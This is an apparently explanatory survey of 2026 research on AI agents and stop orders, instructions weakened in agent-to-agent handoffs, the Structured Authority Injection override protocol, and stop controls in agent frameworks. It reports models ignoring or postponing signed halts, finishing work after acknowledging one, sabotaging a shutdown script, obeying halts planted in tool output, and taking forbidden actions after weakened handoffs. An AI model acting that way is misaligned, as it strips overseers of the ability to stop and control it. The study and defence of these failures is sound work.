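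Those two OpenAI models never stopped in 40 runs, so their true rate of stopping on that task is unlikely to be above 9%. The models' age is a bigger limitation than the small samples, because OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models. The task was also short and harmless. An agent that runs two more commands to read a server's memory and load may be wrapping up rather than defying anyone, and the experiment had no way to distinguish the two. Munirathinam's standard allows only the steps needed to leave a safe state, so these runs still count as failures, but they don't show whether the same agents would have continued deleting files.

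### Halts sent to models of 2026

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on a much larger scale. They took recordings of agents doing programming and command-line tasks, cut each one off at some point, inserted an order to stop and recorded the model's next response. They ran 63,000 tests, using seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six versions of the order and ten positions for each.

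The order carried a digital signature. The agent's instructions identified the trusted operator's key and listed four possible responses: stop, postpone, refuse or ask the harness to check the signature. The agent could stop without checking the signature first. Postponing, refusing or continuing the task counted as non-compliance.

On average, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed in no more than 0.3% of tests on any set. These results are much better than GPT-4o's, though the instructions also explained in advance how to respond to an order to stop.

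Biyani and colleagues also sent the six orders without a signature or any way to check them. In a third test, they hid one order in files and database results that the agent read during its work. This order claimed that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt, but stopping was the wrong response.

| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Failed to comply, signed order | Failed to comply, unsigned order | Stopped for a hidden order |
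|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

In the developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the harness had confirmed the signature. In about a quarter of the non-compliant responses there, the agent said that the task came first. In nearly a fifth, the agent accepted the order but chose "postpone", without asking for more time or mentioning unfinished work. These agents apparently meant to obey but picked the wrong command.

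Other agents misread the order. One version warned that the agent had used 95% of its token budget and told it to stop at once. Kimi treated this as a deadline and replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." Without signatures, this version produced the most non-compliance on both sets of benchmark tasks, up to 31%. But in the developers' sessions, the plainest order, "Stop now, please", did worst, so the results don't point to one best wording.

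On the benchmark tasks, non-compliant agents usually issued their next command instead of refusing, so a principal who watched only for refusals would miss most failures. Because the harness blocked these commands, the tests show what the agents tried to do but not what damage the commands would have caused. The tests also don't show whether an agent that chose to stop would have stayed stopped.

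The models may have behaved better because they recognised a test. Two other models estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged about 95% for the programming tasks and 97.5% for Terminal-Bench 2, but 79% for the developers' sessions, about the same as for genuine transcripts from everyday use. Four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had no recorded failures in the developers' sessions, so their good results don't depend only on the more obvious tests.

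An earlier experiment produced more alarming results. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish warned models partway through a series of problems that a shutdown script was about to run, and some models sabotaged the script to keep working. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the models they tested could instead count as evidence against widespread resistance. The low rates for signed orders fit that reading, but Biyani and colleagues gave agents no way to tamper with the shutdown mechanism.

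### Whether to trust a halt in tool output

The agents that ignored Munirathinam's halt in the command output can be defended on good grounds. Anyone who can write to a file or a web page could put such a notice there, and under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, text in tool outputs has no authority by default. Munirathinam accepts that a malicious server could send the signal to manipulate an agent. If purchasing agents obeyed every halt they read, a supplier could add one to its website to stop them before they compared its prices with competitors'.

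This danger is real for at least some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden orders, while Fable 5 stopped for only one. But Fable 5 also failed to comply with 23% of the unsigned orders that it should have obeyed, which fell to zero when it could check the signature. Its distrust was therefore useful only when the harness also let it recognise a genuine order.

Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents without such a check can reduce one failure only by increasing the other. However, their results suggest that models can partly distinguish the two cases. The hidden order used the message about a human overseer, and models stopped for it in 64 of 224 runs (29%). When models received the same message openly but unsigned during Terminal-Bench tasks, only 3.1% of responses failed to comply. The unsigned column in the table shows worse compliance because it averages all six versions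 of the order.

Distrust also can't explain every failure in the server check. When the halt instruction was in the conversation, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini acknowledged it in all 20 runs and still finished their work. An agent that doubted the message could have paused and asked its operator. That would have delayed a health check by a few minutes, while ignoring a genuine halt during a deletion could do much more harm.

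Making agents readier to stop can also make them stop when they should continue. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on multi-stage analyses, which they should stop if an earlier stage had failed. Explicit permission to stop raised the share of cases where GPT-6 Astra correctly stopped from 23% to 79%, but lowered the share where it correctly continued from 82% to 67%. Nobody ordered the agents to halt, so these figures measure their judgement rather than obedience.

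The interceptor doesn't solve the problem of forged halts either. It responds to a particular line of text, so it would stop just as reliably if an attacker copied that line from the published standard. The 60 runs without a halt contained only ordinary output, so they did not test this. A safer interceptor would verify a signature first, or accept halts only through a channel that web pages and files can't write to.

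A signature protects only the exact text the operator signed. An orchestrator would therefore have to pass the original order and its signature to its subagents, because they couldn't use the signature to check a paraphrase.

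## Experiments on requirements passed from agent to agent

An orchestrator usually tells its subagents about a change in its own words. This rewording can weaken a requirement even when it mentions everything in the original. Suppose the finance manager in the purchasing example writes, "Place no order above $1,000 until I have approved the supplier." If the orchestrator relays this as "The manager likes to approve suppliers for large orders", it turns a condition into advice. If it writes "Supplier approval is under way", a purchasing agent may treat the missing approval as background information. If it sends only a summary of the day's messages, it may leave out the $1,000 limit.

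Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, use the term "constraint drift" for a safety constraint losing force as agents summarise, delegate and act. By their definition, a constraint has force if it is available when an agent acts and tied to the agent's authority to act. Software must also be able to check the action's effects against the constraint, and people must be able to reconstruct later why the system allowed the action. In one of their illustrations, a coding agent's rule against deleting anything outside one folder becomes "clean up irrelevant files".

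Most of the paper argues for a new design. Its one experiment applied new checks for leaks of private data to 4,979 existing recordings of agents at work. A filter on the final answer reduced the share of recordings with leaks in that answer from 27% to 3%, but 69% still had leaks in messages between agents. An acceptable final answer can therefore hide an earlier failure. The experiment did not test whether instructions weaken when agents relay them.

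### A missing approval that no longer blocks anything

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that directly with simulated office tasks in which the user wants something that isn't allowed because a condition hasn't been met. In one task, the user wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but company policy requires a security review first, and nobody has approved the summary.

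In each run, a reviewer agent reads the full policy and identifies the problem, a second agent writes a handoff, and an executor agent reads the handoff and chooses an action from a list. The executor sees the goal and any deadline but not the full policy. In the paper's main example, the second agent describes the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

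The main experiment had 1,296 runs across six model configurations: MiniMax-M2.7, GPT-5.4-mini, two sizes of Qwen3.5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without extended reasoning. The reviewer identified the problem correctly in every run, so any later failure came from the handoff or the executor.

In the control runs, the handoff contained the whole requirement: the order to stop, the unmet condition, who could resolve it, and what the agent could do in the meantime. In the other runs, the second agent rewrote the requirement under conditions that encouraged a particular distortion. Sun and colleagues counted the requirement as weakened if the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it, or left out details the executor needed to act on it.

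| What the handoff did | Runs | Requirement weakened | Executor chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on the whole requirement (controls) | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 120 | 77% | 61% |
| Cited an earlier exception as a precedent | 120 | 38% | 24% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 72 | 76% | 33% |
| Put an existing plan before the requirement | 72 | 65% | 29% |
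| Summarised it several times | 72 | 97% | 32% |
| Summarised it but kept a fixed set of fields | 72 | 28% | 0% |

These figures don't estimate how often ordinary handoffs fail, because the researchers designed the conditions to put pressure on the requirement. The repeated summaries were simulated by having one model write the whole series in a single response. The researchers also instructed the executor to treat an explicit requirement as binding but to proceed despite a caveat, which made a weakened handoff more likely to lead to a forbidden action.

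The scoring relied partly on labels from the model that wrote each handoff. As a check, five other models judged 240 handoffs without knowing which condition each came from. By majority vote, they found the requirement weakened in 2% of the handoffs meant to preserve it and 90% of the rest.

The results varied greatly between models. Across all conditions, including the controls, DeepSeek weakened the requirement in about two-thirds of its runs and the larger Qwen model in 16%. GPT-5.4-mini weakened it in 23% but never chose the forbidden action. With extended reasoning, DeepSeek weakened the requirement slightly less often but chose the forbidden action more often, in 58% of runs compared with 43% without it.

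### Whether the message or the recipient is at fault

An executor that breaks a requirement may have received a damaged message or ignored an intact one. In the 336 control runs, where the message was intact, no executor chose the forbidden action, so the failures in the other runs began with the handoff. Agents don't always obey intact messages, however. In Munirathinam's halt experiment, GPT-4o acknowledged an order to stop but finished its work anyway. Those agents were in the middle of a job, while the executors here only had to pick one action from a list.

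Sun and colleagues then replayed 64 handoffs, 95% of which had weakened the requirement, making one change at a time. They either repaired the message or left it alone and changed what the executor was told. Each version had 128 runs.

| Change | Executor recognised the requirement | Executor chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 85% |
| Message: restored all four parts | 99% | 0% |
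| Message: restored everything except the order to stop | 41% | 7% |
| Executor: told to check for a visible authorisation | 77% | 2% |
| Executor: told to request human approval | 86% | 0% |

Both remedies almost eliminated forbidden actions, but only the first corrected the handoff message. The second made the executor more careful, but the next agent to read the same handoff would still get the weakened requirement. A manager who checked only the system's purchases would not know that the limit had disappeared from the agents' notes.

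Another comparison, with 64 newly written handoffs for each version, shows which part of a requirement makes the executor comply. Adding only a label marking the requirement as a stop reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 81% to zero. Adding only the unmet condition, such as the missing approval, still left the rate at 73%. The executor therefore needed to know that it had to stop until someone gave approval, and stating that approval was missing was not enough.

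However, the repairs updated the handoff's status fields as well as its wording. Those that restored the permitted alternative also updated the recommended action. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a better-worded sentence would achieve by itself.

### Tentative statements that become firm

Handoffs can also make a statement stronger. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a sales office with six roles. At a meeting, a finance manager personally leans towards giving a customer an 18% discount. The pricing committee, which must approve the discount, has never seen the request. Only the first agent reads the transcript. The others work from summaries and records, and one of them eventually decides whether to email the customer.

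Of the 146 first summaries that could be scored, 137 (94%) did not convey how tentative the manager's support was. Errors about the scope of the request appeared in at most 3.3% of documents at any stage. In about a quarter of the 150 runs, the customer received an email that misstated whether the discount had been approved or even submitted for approval.

For overrides, this means that agents may act on a change nobody has ordered. If the manager in the purchasing example writes, "I'm leaning towards cutting the furniture budget", an agent several handoffs away may read that she has cut it.

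Weakening a required approval and overstating a tentative one both make it easier to go ahead. Time pressure may explain part of this pattern. When Ma and colleagues moved the end of the quarter from 18 days away to 120 and removed the urgency from the transcript, the number of runs with false emails fell from 9 of 30 to 5. But the agents also sent fewer emails, and fewer of their emails were correct.

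Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found a similar loss of qualifications when agents wrote an advertisement. They call this semantic drift, a change in a message's meaning as agents pass it on. Only the first of three agents saw the technical report on the product. It interpreted the report, the second wrote an advertisement from that interpretation, and the third polished the text.

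GPT-5 compared each final advertisement with the report and scored the drift from 1 (accurate) to 10 (fabricated). The researchers used five product reports and ran each three times. The average scores for the five reports ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. A score of 4 to 6 means the advertisement omitted important limits, and the rubric's example is a product advertised as "beach-ready" that is waterproof only in pools. Of the 61 errors the researchers classified, 32 were omissions, 24 exaggerations, three misrepresentations and two fabrications.

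This is weak evidence about handoffs in particular, because no single agent wrote an advertisement directly from the report for comparison, and advertising copy tends to exaggerate anyway. The judge scored only the final version, so the results don't show which agent introduced each error. The study also shares two authors with *EAIR*, so the two are not fully independent.

In another of their experiments, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ambiguous travel and trading requests. It responded with clarifying questions when working alone, but no agent in a pipeline ever did. For example, the first agent chose one of several places called Springfield and passed on its guess as though the user had specified it.

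### How losses add up

A small risk of losing an instruction at each handoff compounds over a long chain. If each handoff preserves an instruction with probability *p*, and the handoffs succeed or fail independently, then *n* handoffs preserve it with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.97, the chance of losing the instruction is 14.1% over five handoffs and 26.3% over ten.

Suppose the purchasing system has grown. The manager tells the orchestrator, the orchestrator tells eight regional agents, and each regional agent tells one purchasing agent. Every purchasing agent depends on three handoffs, and all eight share the first.

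Any one branch correct: 0.97³ = 0.913

All eight correct: 0.97 × (0.97²)⁸ = 0.97¹⁷ = 0.596

Raising 0.913 to the eighth power gives 0.481, which is too low because it counts the shared handoff eight times. With the correct figure, about four changes in ten still do not reach all the purchasing agents intact, but a spot check of one agent would find a problem less than one time in ten.

The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, because agents built on the same model may misread the same sentence in the same way. The table compares independent errors with an extreme case in which the regional agents' handoffs all succeed or fail together, and the purchasing agents' handoffs do the same as a separate group. In the last row, errors are independent, but each recipient compares its instruction with the original and repairs two out of every three losses.

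| Assumption | One branch correct | All eight correct | All eight wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.913 | 0.596 | 0.030 |
| Shared errors | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.087 |
| Independent errors, with checks | 0.970 | 0.843 | 0.010 |

Shared errors make it more likely that all eight agents are right, but they also nearly triple the chance that all eight are wrong. They are also harder to detect, because the purchasing agents always agree when errors are fully shared. With independent errors, these agents end up with different instructions 37% of the time, and the manager could notice that their work doesn't match.

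The experiments partly support this concern. In the sales office, 9 of 15 runs with DeepSeek V3.2 ended in a false email, compared with one run with Grok 4.3. A system built on one model may therefore have the same weakness at every handoff. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues measured how often two copies of a model make the same mistake when given the same message.

No single value of *p* fits the data either. In the sales office, the first handoff nearly always lost the manager's hesitancy and almost never changed the scope of the request. In Sun and colleagues' test of summaries, one light summary weakened the requirement in 25% of runs, so two independent ones should weaken it in 44%. Two summaries weakened it in all 48 runs, though that version also used different wording and fields.

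Another assumption of the model is that a lost instruction is never recovered. In 60 of the 96 sales office runs where an error appeared, later agents caught it before it reached the customer, usually when the sales agent decided whether to send the email. These agents did not have the transcript. With it, they could also have recovered details that the first summary left out.

Comparing two altered versions is less reliable. In 50 runs, the customer record and the deal summary disagreed about the discount. The agent combining them chose the version that sounded more like a decision 41 times and the more cautious one 9 times, and it never reported the contradiction. When Ma and colleagues told agents to prefer the cautious version, false emails fell from 9 of 30 runs to 5, and the agents sent as many emails as before.

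*AgentAsk* (2025) classifies 824 errors at the links between agents and recommends a short check of the required details at every handoff. A recipient using the same model might also misread the original, but ordinary software can compare an amount or a date without interpreting the message.

### Forwarding the original words

The most direct remedy is verbatim forwarding: the harness copies the principal's message unchanged to every agent. The closest evidence comes from the 336 control runs, but the handoffs in those runs contained a complete description that the researchers had prepared. They therefore don't show how well agents would follow a user's own words, which may be vaguer.

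*Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (Fernandez, 2026) offers indirect support. The study measured how distinct texts about more and less truthful political claims remained in a pipeline that judged those claims. Passing the text on unchanged preserved the distinction, while a critical rewrite reduced it by about 17%. The study measured similarity between texts rather than obedience, and Fernandez corrected several figures from its first version.

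If the manager's change takes 200 tokens, copying it to all 17 agents in the enlarged purchasing system adds only 3,400. The bigger problem is that the original message may not specify what each agent should do. With the earlier $5,000 budget limit, for instance, the orchestrator would still have to add each agent's share. It could put this below the original and label it as its own interpretation, so that an agent could notice if the two conflicted.

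### Putting requirements into fields

A handoff can also have separate fields for details such as the order to stop and the unmet condition. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, summaries that kept these fields weakened the requirement in 28% of runs, compared with 97% for repeated summaries without them. The summaries with these fields never led to a forbidden action.

Fields can also introduce errors, as they did in the sales office. The customer record had a status field with four options, none of which meant "one manager likes the idea but the committee hasn't seen it". The discount's decision status most often went wrong first in this record. Adding four more fields didn't reduce false emails, which rose from 9 of 30 runs to 12, a difference that could be chance. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents may have taken a completed approval field as proof that someone had reviewed the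 request.

Fields seem more dependable when software copies them than when each agent fills them in again. In another experiment by Ma and colleagues, an assistant asked a specialist agent for information on behalf of an employee, and the employee received restricted data in 70 of 90 runs. After they changed the workflow so that the employee's permissions travelled with the request, the employee received restricted data in none of 20 new runs with one model. However, somebody must decide in advance which fields the system needs, and an unusual requirement may not fit any of them.

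### Letting agents consult the principal's instruction

Agents could instead look up the original instruction when they need it, or ask the principal, but they often don't. In the experiment with the restricted data, the specialist could ask who the employee was and what they were allowed to see. It used this channel in six of the 90 runs, and never to ask about permissions.

An experiment on customer compensation had a similar result. Five service agents could each pay a customer up to $20 without approval, but a handbook they could search set a limit of $40 per customer per quarter. Payments exceeded the limit in 48 of 60 runs. The agent that crossed the limit had searched the handbook in only six of those 48 runs. A new limit would work only if the harness showed it to the agents or enforced it in the payment tool.

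Even an automatic answer can come too late to prevent an error. In one version of the sales office, any mention of a large discount triggered a query to the pricing committee's representative. The query went through in 29 of 30 runs, but seven still ended with a false email, compared with nine when there was no automatic query. Some records already contained the error when the reply arrived, and the agents did not always correct them.

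Agents wouldn't need to ask if each had the full conversation, but Huang and colleagues warn that this would use many more tokens. They didn't measure how many more, but copying a 50,000-token conversation to all 17 agents in the purchasing system would add 850,000 tokens. It would also expose anything confidential in the conversation to every agent.

Agents that see an instruction directly may also follow it for too long. In a simulated trading team, Huang and colleagues showed all three agents a user's order never to sell, although the team's main goal was to protect the user's money. In four of six runs, the team never sold, even after bad news about the investment. The user had not withdrawn the order, so the agents had some reason to keep following it. But if a principal replaces an instruction that every agent has read, each agent needs to learn that the old version no longer applies.

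## Structured Authority Injection: overrides as typed records

Fields seem to protect a requirement best when software copies them from agent to agent. A principal could therefore put the override itself into fields before any agent can reword it. *Structured Authority Injection* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for this, called SAI. It is for systems in which a language model plans the work of others, such as a team of robots, and a human operator sometimes has to correct the plan.

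Tran and colleagues see two problems with corrections written in ordinary prose. The planning model can misread them, because no software checks the text first. Corrections can also lose influence as later text piles up in the model's input, which the researchers call authority erosion. Structured Authority Injection (SAI) replaces the prose with a form to prevent misreading, and repeats the completed form in every prompt to prevent erosion.

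### From the form to the prompt

SAI uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to tools. The model usually calls the tools, but in SAI only the operator's interface can call the ones that create overrides. The planning model has no access to them.

Suppose the finance manager in the purchasing example hears on Monday that one supplier, Northway, is under review for selling faulty chairs. She wants no orders from Northway until the review ends. In the form, she picks "constraint" as the type, "exclude supplier" as the action and "Northway" as the supplier. A server checks that the request comes from her and that every field has a valid value. If she misspelled the supplier's name, the server could reject the form before any model read it.

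The server adds the accepted record to a list, and the software puts the list at the start of every later prompt to the orchestrator. The orchestrator can read the list but can't edit it. The next time it plans, its prompt includes the ban, so it should assign no more orders to Northway. Until then it hasn't received the ban, and a purchasing agent that is halfway through an order from Northway continues with it.

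A form can also remove some ambiguity. The manager's earlier message, "Cut the remaining budget to $5,000", left it unclear when to start counting. A form with a single field for total spending would have made her enter $27,000.

Tran and colleagues also present SAI as a defence against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or tool result to take control of an agent. Planted text can't delete the ban on Northway, because only the operator's interface can change the list. But the text could still persuade the orchestrator to order from Northway, since the list is only text that the model reads. The software enforces who may write a record and what it may contain, but not whether the model follows it.

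### Three classes in a fixed order

SAI has three classes of override. A constraint rules something out, such as a supplier or, for robots, part of the floor. A priority changes which tasks come first. A strategy guides the general approach, for example by preferring local suppliers. If records conflict, constraints outrank priorities and priorities outrank strategies.

The software applies this order by sorting the list each time it builds a prompt. Sorting doesn't remove anything, so a priority that conflicts with a constraint stays in the prompt, and the model has to infer that the constraint takes precedence.

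By Thursday the office still has no desks, and the manager submits a priority that puts desks first, for delivery on Friday. Only Northway can deliver that quickly. The review cleared Northway on Wednesday, but nobody removed Monday's constraint banning it. The ban takes precedence over the new priority, so the desks don't come.

In a conversation, she might have written, "Northway is fine again, so get the desks from them." Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, this later instruction would supersede the earlier one. With SAI, she has to remember the old record and remove it herself.

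Still, the fixed order usefully prevents an urgent request from cancelling a safety rule just because the request came later. In the office tasks of Sun and colleagues, for example, SAI would rank the security review above the deadline. The order works well for rules that should survive time pressure, as long as someone removes the ones that no longer apply.

The server could warn the manager about conflicts, but it would only detect those that show up in the fields. "Desks by Friday" doesn't name a supplier, so the server would need data on which suppliers can deliver by then.

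The fixed order also can't settle a conflict between two constraints. Tran and colleagues assume a single trusted supervisor and acknowledge that a system with several supervisors would first need another way to resolve disagreements among them.

### When a constraint ends

Tran and colleagues are inconsistent about how long a constraint lasts. They define it as lasting until the operator lifts it, but their later description and their algorithm also delete constraints when the job is complete. The algorithm has no step for lifting one earlier. This matters whenever the review of Northway and the purchasing job end at different times.

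| Situation | If constraints last until lifted | If a developer follows the algorithm exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The review ends while the agents are still buying | The manager lifts the ban | The ban stays until the job is complete |
| The job ends while the review continues | The ban carries over to the next job | The software deletes the ban |

The algorithm therefore keeps the ban too long in the first case and drops it too early in the second. The second error is more dangerous, because the manager has no reason to check a ban she never lifted, and the agents could buy faulty chairs on the next job. A required field for when each constraint ends (on a date, at the end of the job or when the operator cancels it) would prevent this.

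After the manager lifts the ban and the record disappears from the prompt, the orchestrator's history may still contain a plan to buy desks elsewhere with slower delivery.

### Gains and losses in the robot test

Tran and colleagues tested SAI with nine models in eight simulated scenarios, where the model assigned tasks to robots that had to travel to them. They ran each condition five times and scored it by the share of tasks completed. The table shows some of the largest changes in both directions.

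| Scenario | Model | Without SAI | With SAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4, late interrupt | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| | ASI1 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 5, blocked task | ASI1, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 8 | GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | ASI1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Across the 72 combinations of model and scenario, the score rose in 18, fell in 13 and stayed the same in 40. If each of the 31 changes had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, there would have been 18 or more gains nearly a quarter of the time. The results have no error bars. In the late-interrupt scenario, the average over the nine models fell from 0.83 to 0.78.

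Tran and colleagues excluded the remaining combination, DeepSeek-R1 in scenario 7. With SAI, the model used all 4,096 of its output tokens reasoning about the records and its seven tasks before assigning any robot. An operator would count that as a failure, and SAI contributed to it by making the prompt longer.

The paper's abstract also reports that SAI shortened prompts by up to 38% in the strongest models. That figure comes from GPT-4o in scenario 7, where the average prompt fell from 15,141 tokens to 9,328. GPT-4o's score in the same scenario dropped by 0.43, or three tasks out of seven, so the reduction is hardly a success. Qwen3-32B's prompts in that scenario nearly tripled in length.

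Task completion scores also may not reflect wasted effort, because a planner can finish every task even after sending robots to places they can't reach. Tran and colleagues therefore measured the share of time robots were stuck. With SAI, it fell from 24% to 14% for Llama 3.3 70B but rose from 11% to 16% for GPT-4o.

Neither a model's size nor its family predicted whether SAI would help. Tran and colleagues sensibly recommend testing each model with records of realistic length before relying on it.

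### What the comparison leaves untested

The planner without SAI received no correction. In scenario 5, an obstacle blocked one task, and the uncorrected planner kept sending the same robot to it. With SAI, the planner sent its robots elsewhere. This shows that a correction can help a planner, but a plain sentence such as "The upper-left target is unreachable" might have worked just as well. Testing whether the form matters would have required a third group of planners that received the same correction in prose.

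The test also never overrode a planner during a run. The override was in place before the first planning step, even in the late-interrupt scenario, where the "interrupt" was a new task that appeared at the tenth time step.

Tran and colleagues conclude that SAI eliminates the ambiguity and erosion that affect free-text overrides. But their experiment had no free-text group, so it can't show that models misread typed records less often or follow them for longer. It also doesn't show how quickly a planner responds to a record that arrives mid-job.

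*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) is the closest test of typed messages against free text. Two small models planned moves in 50 simple text games. When a plan contained an impossible command, such as opening a chest that was already open, software rejected it and the model tried again, up to four attempts in total. The researchers varied the feedback the model received after a rejection.

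| Feedback after a rejected plan | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| General error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Fields for the faulty command and its place in the plan | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| The same details and a list of possible commands, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same details and a list of possible commands, in fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

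The models needed the list of possible commands, and did about equally well whether it came in prose or in fields. They took somewhat fewer attempts with fields (130 instead of 147 for Qwen, 149 instead of 161 for Llama). The feedback came from software, not from a person who had changed her mind, so the result may not apply to overrides. But it suggests that a form would help mainly by making the operator supply details she might otherwise leave out.

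### Repeating the rule

The evidence is better for keeping a rule prominent in the model's context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight style rules at the start of a long conversation about a server fault. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time.

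Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions fade while requirements persist is broader than the data support. If it held generally, constraints like the ban on Northway would be at risk. But at turn 25, Mistral still complied with each of two of the other four prohibitions at least 97% of the time, and Gemma 4 31B almost never broke any rule. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions every few turns, and SAI restates them in every prompt, but the experiment didn't test whether restating them helps.

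*The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports a more direct test of repetition, in which models followed an instruction 65% of the time when it was repeated and 26% of the time when it appeared only in a tool's description. The instruction's content still explained about four times as much of the variation in compliance as its placement did.

A persistent list also protects rules when the harness summarises a long conversation. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never exceeded their authority when the summary kept the limits on what they could do, but did so in 87% of cases when it left those limits out. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) points out that a summariser that doesn't distinguish rules from other sentences shortens both. SAI's records are already labelled by type, so the software can copy them unchanged. It could also copy a plain sentence unchanged if the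 operator marked it as a rule.

### Position and rank

SAI also relies on the model to give extra weight to the records at the head of the prompt. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open-weight models with conflicting instructions, such as two ways of naming the same field. When both instructions were in one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either one obeyed the first.

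The result changed when the operator's instruction was in the system message and the conflicting one came in a later message. The models then followed the operator's instruction in at most 17% of those replies for Qwen 3 models and 42% for Qwen 3.5, but in 63% and 76% for the two gpt-oss models. A model may therefore follow a record at the start of the prompt over the text just below it, but still follow a later message over that record.

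Other studies of position found different results. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that models were more likely to follow the later of two conflicting constraints in a single instruction, and *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent effect of position when models had many instructions to follow. A developer would have to test the chosen model with prompts like the ones it will receive.

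Laddha and colleagues' results may also help explain why GPT-OSS-20B did so badly in the late-interrupt scenario. The operator's instruction won in 63% of this model's usable replies when they left out those in which it took no action, but in only 35% when they included them. A planner that does nothing when its instructions seem to conflict would leave its robots idle. But nobody has tested this explanation on the robot scenarios, and it does not cover ASI1.

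Models don't reliably follow a declared ranking either. Laddha and colleagues labelled instructions with priority numbers and told the models that the lower number wins. Even with two levels, every model followed the rule in fewer than 95% of usable replies. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) placed an explicit precedence rule at the top of the prompt. GPT-OSS followed it in 97% to 100% of runs for three kinds of conflict, while the smallest model broke it in 59% of runs for one kind of conflict and 64% for another.

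Rankings with many levels are harder still. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 12 levels of priority, and frontier models passed only about 40% of the tests. SAI's planners should do better, because SAI has only three classes and a model had to get every instruction right to pass one of those tests. Still, SAI's software could prevent some of these errors by removing the losing record whenever the fields make a conflict obvious.

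### What a valid record cannot ensure

The server can check that a value is allowed, but not that it is what the operator meant. Suppose the manager's form has fields for both total and remaining spending, and she enters $5,000 as the total when she meant the remainder. The agents have already spent $22,000, so this limit would block all further purchases. The form would still pass every check, because $5,000 is a valid budget. A preview such as "This will stop all purchases" would probably do more to catch the mistake than stricter validation.

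Recording an override also doesn't ensure that the planner follows it. *TellOnce* (2026) studied how coding agents use corrections from earlier tasks. Agents with an ordinary memory system violated 57.5% of the applicable preferences. The payment tool could block orders from Northway whatever the orchestrator planned, but SAI doesn't include such a check at the point of action.

*Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) splits the work between a language model and conventional planning software. The model translates an operator's mid-mission instruction from ordinary language into a command such as "change task priority", and the planner then adjusts the task's weight and reassigns the robots. The model can still misinterpret the instruction, but once it has translated it correctly, the change no longer depends on the model following it.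 This approach suits changes that a planner can express as numbers or map features, and would be harder to use for a new goal such as equipping home workers.

A record at the head of the orchestrator's prompt also does not reach the purchasing agents. They learn of the ban only if the orchestrator tells them, and it may weaken the wording when it does. The harness could copy the record into every agent's prompt, but SAI has no step in which agents confirm that they received it. *HMCF* (2025), an earlier system for robot teams, has such a step. Its operators can address one robot or all of them, and the robots' agents confirm the instruction and check that they can carry out their new tasks before they start.

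## Stop buttons in agent frameworks

Structured Authority Injection works only if the planning model follows the record it reads. If the harness blocks the action, a stop can work even when the model ignores a halt request. Many developers build their harness with an agent framework, a ready-made library that may let a person approve the work, cancel it or set a time limit.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested stop controls in six open-source frameworks. Each framework let through at least one action that an operator would have expected it to stop. The tests used small fixed programs instead of a language model, so any failure had to come from the framework or from how it ran the tool. Each program set up one control and one side effect, and logged when the side effect happened.

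### Four requirements and how they fail

Khan sets out what an operator would reasonably expect from a stop:

1. While an approval is pending, none of the actions it is supposed to hold back takes place.
2. A rejected action never takes place.
3. Resuming the work doesn't repeat an action.
4. After the software reports a cancellation or timeout, nothing more happens.

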